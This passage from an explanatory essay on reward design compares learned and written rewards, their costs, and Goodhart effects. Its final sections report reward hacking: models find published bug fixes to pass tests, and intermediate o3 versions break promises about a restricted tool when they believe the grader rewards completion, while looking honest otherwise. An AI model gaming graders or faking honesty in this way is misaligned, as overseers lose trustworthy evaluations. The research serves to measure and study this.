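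In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the square, which required the agent to move a boulder out of that player's way. The agent kept helping in new grids after the caregiver had gone. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if the caregiver had rewarded it for moving the boulder, it would have learned to value moving boulders. When too little time with the caregiver left the internal reward with only a twelfth of the usual training data, the agent learned to walk in loops that earned internal reward without ever reaching the square.

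Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a comparison with direct RL, because one agent trained on the true reward. But both agents used the same standard algorithm on a tiny grid, so this does not show that an agent with internalised values can match a strong RL agent on a hard task. The internal reward is also much more like an RLHF reward model than anything in the hypothalamus. The experiment supports the idea that an agent can keep using learned values without supervision, but it does not show that copying the brain helps.

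### Do human-like concepts help a machine learn human values?

A designer can also borrow the way people group things without copying their motives. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether this helps a machine learn values faster and more safely. They use the term "representational alignment" for the match between a machine's groupings and people's.

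Suppose a robot steals some candy and its owner rates this 30 points below neutral. In the simplest form of the method, the robot predicts the rating of another action by multiplying −30 by that action's similarity to stealing candy. If it puts the similarity of stealing a wallet at 0.8, it will expect a rating of −24 and avoid doing it. If it puts the similarity at only 0.1, it will expect −3 and may have to steal a wallet to learn how bad that is.

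Wynn and colleagues wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate how moral each one was from 0 to 100 and to judge how similar the actions were. They then took similarity scores from 16 models that turn text into lists of numbers and from four versions of GPT, and gave each set of scores to a simple learner. The learner had 1,000 steps to learn from people's ratings of 25 actions, with ten random options at each step. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The researchers ran this 100 times for each model.

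Learners with more human-like similarity scores chose better actions and made fewer choices rated below 50, both while learning and afterwards. The researchers repeated the test for ten kinds of judgement, including honesty and fairness, and found a similar pattern for nine. The exception was judging an action's difficulty, where human-like scores gave no significant advantage on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty varies too much from person to person.

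Wynn and colleagues also simulated the learning with invented ratings, deliberately corrupting the similarity scores by different amounts. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported a correlation of 0.65 to 0.75 between alignment and average reward over more than 2,300 runs. That result is less impressive than it looks, because they calculated the correct similarities from the ratings themselves, so an uncorrupted table revealed which actions had similar ratings. The experiment with real people is better evidence because their similarity judgements came from a separate question.

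A poor model of human concepts can be worse than none. In the simulations, learners with badly corrupted similarity scores did worse than a standard method that ignored similarity. Human concepts are also not best for every task. When the researchers replaced the moral ratings with the number of characters in each description, similarity in length helped, but similarity as humans see it did not.

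These results partly support Cannell's belief that human-like assumptions are useful for learning what people value. They don't resolve Christiano's doubt that such an AI could compete with the best RL agents, because the learner only picked actions from a list and never had to plan. The human-like scores came from models trained on text, so developers may already be getting much of this benefit without studying the brain.

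### Training on brain recordings

Marblestone described a more direct way to give a network human concepts. Developers usually train an image classifier to output a label such as "cat". They could also train it to predict the brain activity of a person looking at the same picture, so that it reduces

label error + λ × brain-activity error

where λ sets how much the recordings count. A choice among 1,000 labels carries at most 10 bits of information per picture, whereas a recording contains many measurements. The extra signal might push the network to represent cats as people do, and so make it harder to fool with slightly altered images.

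Marblestone mentioned a related experiment by Joel Dapello, who placed a model of the early visual cortex in front of an image network and improved its results on some measures. Other researchers train networks to imitate the responses of parts of the brain. Academic groups and new companies are also starting to train AI on brain data, but Marblestone described no result in which such a system competed with a strong RL agent.

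The main obstacle is collecting enough brain recordings. Marblestone joked that developers would already be training on brain signals if every iPhone were also a brain scanner. The benefit of brain data may also be limited, since networks trained on ordinary images already predict activity in the visual cortex better than neuroscientists' older models do.

Recordings of people looking at cats could at most teach an AI how people see cats. To learn how people come to care about cats, researchers would need to record or map the steering circuits and then work out which of their signals act as rewards.

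## What does each approach cost?

Unlike supplying brain recordings, saying which of two short clips looks better is something almost anyone can do. Christiano and colleagues calculated the cost of these judgements in 2017. Their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so the roughly 5,000 comparisons for one Atari game took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. A day's training on a rented computer cost about $25. An agent trained on the game's own score needs only the computer, so learning the reward raised the total from about $25 to only about $61, though that is nearly two and a half times as much.

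This comparison favours training directly on a reward, because the Atari games' programmers had already written the scoring. For other tasks, writing a reward also takes human time. Both approaches also need computation and engineering, and a wrong reward can make either perform badly.

### Human data

An Atari agent can need thousands of hours of play, and a person who rewarded it directly would have to watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues' reward network generalised from a few thousand answers, which cut the human time by a factor of about a thousand. The researchers saw little point in reducing the number of answers much further, since computing already cost nearly as much as the labour. In theory, the worst case could require hundreds of millions of answers, even in a miniature game.

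Learning from human comparisons saves the most work when nobody has a reward to start from. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do one backflip after another from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800. Christiano and colleagues found it unclear how anyone would write a reward for such behaviour, so the comparisons replaced engineering work of unknown length.

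Because the judging continues throughout training, people also have to be available at the right times. Christiano and colleagues wanted comparisons to arrive quickly at first and then more slowly, but a contractor did not follow this schedule, which made one robot's progress irregular.

The $36 paid for judgements that anyone could make, but expert judgements cost far more. If a specialist who earns $100 an hour needs ten minutes to compare two medical answers, 5,000 comparisons take 833 hours and cost about $83,000.

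Other human data cost a developer very little, because people produced them for another purpose. The poems that trained RARO already existed, and so did the ten million choices that Binz and colleagues used to train Centaur, their model of human decisions. Collecting those choices again would take about 14,000 hours at five seconds each, and cost roughly $100,000 at the US minimum wage. The cost of the detailed brain models that Cannell had in mind is much harder to estimate, because they depend on future discoveries.

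### Computation

Both approaches train the agent with RL, but the learned-reward approach also needs computation to produce the reward. Cai and colleagues measured the extra time this takes in RARO by running RLVR on the same hardware. A training step took 310 seconds with RARO and 270 with RLVR on Countdown (15% longer), and 330 seconds with RARO and 250 with RLVR on DeepMath (32% longer).

RARO also needed more steps than RLVR to reach a similar score on Countdown, because the critic has to learn to recognise good answers before its judgements are very useful. If it needed twice as many steps, its total training time on Countdown would be 2.3 times that of RLVR. RARO kept the overhead down by using one model as both writer and critic. Bou and colleagues' most successful critics were several times larger than the models they judged, so judging probably took more computation than answering.

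Imitation takes less computing power than either kind of RL. Cai and colleagues trained all their imitation models on eight Nvidia H100 chips, but RL used 16 chips for the smaller models and 32 for the largest.

Direct RL can also need an enormous amount of computation, especially when it starts from scratch. In its longest training run, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games of Go, using 1,600 simulations for each move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that adds up to roughly nine trillion simulations.

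A language model makes far fewer attempts than that, but each one costs much more. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the cost of training on a single task. The model makes 64 attempts and produces 500,000 tokens in each, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Mechanize assumes that each attempt at the task costs $7.50, which brings the total to $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. At $1 per attempt, the same five runs would cost $320. Mechanize has a reason to estimate high, because it sells such tasks and uses the $2,400 figure to argue that developers should pay more for them.

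### Why a written reward is not free

To train a language model on a practical task, a developer needs an environment where the model can act, an instruction, and a grader that scores the result. For a bug fix, the environment might be a copy of a software project from just before someone fixed the bug, and the grader runs the tests that a correct fix should pass. To teach a model to find holiday accommodation, someone has to build an imitation booking website, fill it with realistic listings and work out which listing is the right answer.

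Barber and Denain gathered prices from 18 people who build or use such environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a very complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a good copy of a product as complex as the messaging service Slack at around $300,000. A developer that wants exclusive use of an environment pays four or five times the usual price.

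Reward hacking was the interviewees' main concern about quality. A model asked to fix a bug may search for the published solution, or find it in a later version of the project left in the environment. The tests then pass, although the model didn't work out the fix itself. Few people who write graders anticipate every such trick, and one founder of an environment company described "many many iterations" of checks.

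Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3% at the start. Some developers might discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, so a task can stop being useful even if its grader is perfect.

Hiring more people does not remove these problems. The interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. For example, some contractors may let a language model write the tasks for them. One researcher complained about hastily built websites that had too many faults to be useful for training.

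Training with a learned reward takes more engineering to keep it stable. Cai and colleagues ran RLVR with standard software, unchanged, but RARO needed several additions. They removed these one at a time while training their smallest model on DeepMath, where the full method scored 41.3% and imitation scored 35.7%. The score fell to 35.9% when the critic judged answers without reasoning first, and to 35.4% without the store of earlier answers. Removing either the reasoning or the store eliminated essentially all of the advantage over imitation. Even with every addition, the rewards rose and fell repeatedly when the largest model trained on poetry.

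### Which costs fall with scale?

Companies such as Surge and Mercor used to sell mainly human labels but now sell environments too, so it is hard to divide the industry's spending between the two approaches. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. That sum includes some spending on environments, but the reports behind it give no separate figure for this.

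Computing costs the largest developers much more. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments the following year. Epoch AI, a research group, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on training computation at $4.1 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that total is not limited to training.

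| What the money or time pays for | Route | Figure | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for one Atari game | Learned reward | About 5 hours, $36 | 2017 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Computation for the same game | Learned reward | About $25 | 2017 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Choices used to train Centaur | Model of people | Over 10 million | 2025 | Binz and colleagues |
| Training a critic beside the model | Learned reward | 15% to 32% more time per step, and more steps | 2025–26 | Cai and colleagues |
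| Self-play for AlphaGo Zero | Direct | 29 million games in 40 days | 2017 | Silver and colleagues |
| One task with its grader | Direct | Usually $200 to $2,000 | 2025–26 | Barber and Denain |
| One copy of a website | Direct | About $20,000 | 2025–26 | SemiAnalysis |
| Computation for one task | Direct | $480 per run | 2025–26 | Mechanize |
| Anthropic's environments for a year | Direct | Over $1 billion, discussed | 2025 | Barber and Denain |
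| Anthropic's training computation | Mostly shared | $4.1 billion | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Six Chinese developers' US data labelling | Both | About $500 million a year | 2026 | EconoTimes |

With budgets of this size, a critic could cost about as much as the graders it replaces. If Anthropic had spent all of its $4.1 billion on RL, an extra 15% to 32% per step would have added $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion. The actual increase would be smaller because only part of the money went on RL, but any extra steps would raise it.

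A developer pays once to build a grader or collect comparisons and can then score any number of answers, so the cost per answer falls with use. The computation needed for each answer doesn't fall in the same way. Skilled human time doesn't get cheaper with scale either. As models improve, their old tasks become too easy, and the harder replacements need more expert writers and checkers. The learned-reward approach has a similar problem, since fewer people can tell which of two very good answers is better.

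### The cost of a wrong reward

Even an expensive reward may leave something out. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains why RL so often follows this pattern, with performance improving at first and then getting worse.

Suppose a company trains an agent to run its help desk for ten hours a day. In each hour, the agent can close one hard request, close two easy ones or do nothing. The hard request is worth 3 to the company, and the two easy ones together are worth 1. The company cannot measure this value directly, so it rewards the agent with one point for each request it closes.

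| Stage of training | Hours on hard requests | Hours on easy requests | Idle hours | Written reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| No idle time left | 2 | 8 | 0 | 18 | 14 |
| End | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Training changes the agent's behaviour in whichever way raises the written reward fastest. At first, the agent replaces idle hours with easy requests, and each hour replaced adds 2 points to the written reward and 1 to the true value. When no idle hours remain, it can earn more points only by replacing hard requests with easy ones. Each hour switched adds 1 point to the written reward but takes 2 from the true value. An agent trained on the true value would have spent all ten hours on hard requests, for a true value of 30.

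Karwowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, which arise in this example because the hours must add up to ten and none can be negative. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this space. If the written and true rewards point less than 90 degrees apart, as they do at the help desk (about 71 degrees), moving in the direction of the written reward increases both. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the shape and has to move along it, which may lower the true value.

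To see how often this happens, the researchers generated small environments and pairs of rewards at random. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent optimised the other reward harder. Smaller angles made a fall less likely. Random rewards are not much like the ones careful designers write, so this percentage does not predict how often a real project will go wrong. But it shows that the effect can occur without a software bug or an unusually clever agent.

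They also proved that designers can avoid the fall if they know roughly how wrong the reward might be. The designers set an upper limit on the angle, and training stops when further changes in behaviour add too little written reward. With a limit of 71 degrees, training for the help desk stops once moving an hour from one activity to another adds less than about 1.9 points. Replacing an idle hour adds 2 points, so training continues past that step, but it stops at a true value of 14 because swapping a hard hour for an easy one adds only 1.

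Stopping also gives up some reward, because the rule guards against every true reward within the limit, including many that would have kept rising. In the experiments, the rule always prevented a fall, but it gave up an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The company also can't learn from the rule that hard requests are worth more, so the help desk still falls far short of 30. If the designers set the limit too low, they lose the guarantee.

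The geometry is the same whether a designer wrote the reward or a network learned it from people, and the true reward similarly rises and then falls when an agent over-optimises a learned reward model. But developers can correct a learned reward by collecting more human judgements, as they did in the Atari experiments. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule to decide when an agent needs more information about the true reward. The help desk would reach that point when its idle hours run out.

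### When a model learns to please its grader

Even a reward that is correct on every training task can cause problems later. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts its grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both produce the same answers, so training cannot favour either.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, found a way to tell them apart. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then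 did the same programming tasks.

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Familiarity with comprehensions or loops cannot easily explain the gap, because both copies have read about both. The researchers used training documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test and answer accordingly.

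They applied this to several stages of an RL run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, on average over 14 sets of programming tasks. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved. RL therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, though the strength of the trend varied by task.

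Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete its programming task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise:

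| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the RL run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the RL run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise most of the time when, according to the documents, the grader valued honesty. A developer who saw only those results might conclude that the model was honest. These were intermediate versions, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

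To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second model, which had picked up the cheating less strongly, changed much less. So a model that learns reward hacking on some tasks may also become more inclined to follow its grader on others.

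Inferring the reward from people's behaviour might not prevent this, because this approach also ends with RL on a grader. RARO even rewards its model for passing off an answer as an expert's. Højmark and colleagues did not compare written and learned rewards, so their results don't show which kind makes the problem worse.

Further training may not easily fix the tendency, because a model penalised for breaking promises may learn only that this particular grader checks for broken promises. The researchers expect the tendency to grow as developers do more RL, and recommend testing for it during training. In the programming tests, they needed six separately trained copies of each version of o3 to compare the grader with just one alternative, such as the user. To follow the trend through a long training run, a developer would have to repeat that work at every stage.
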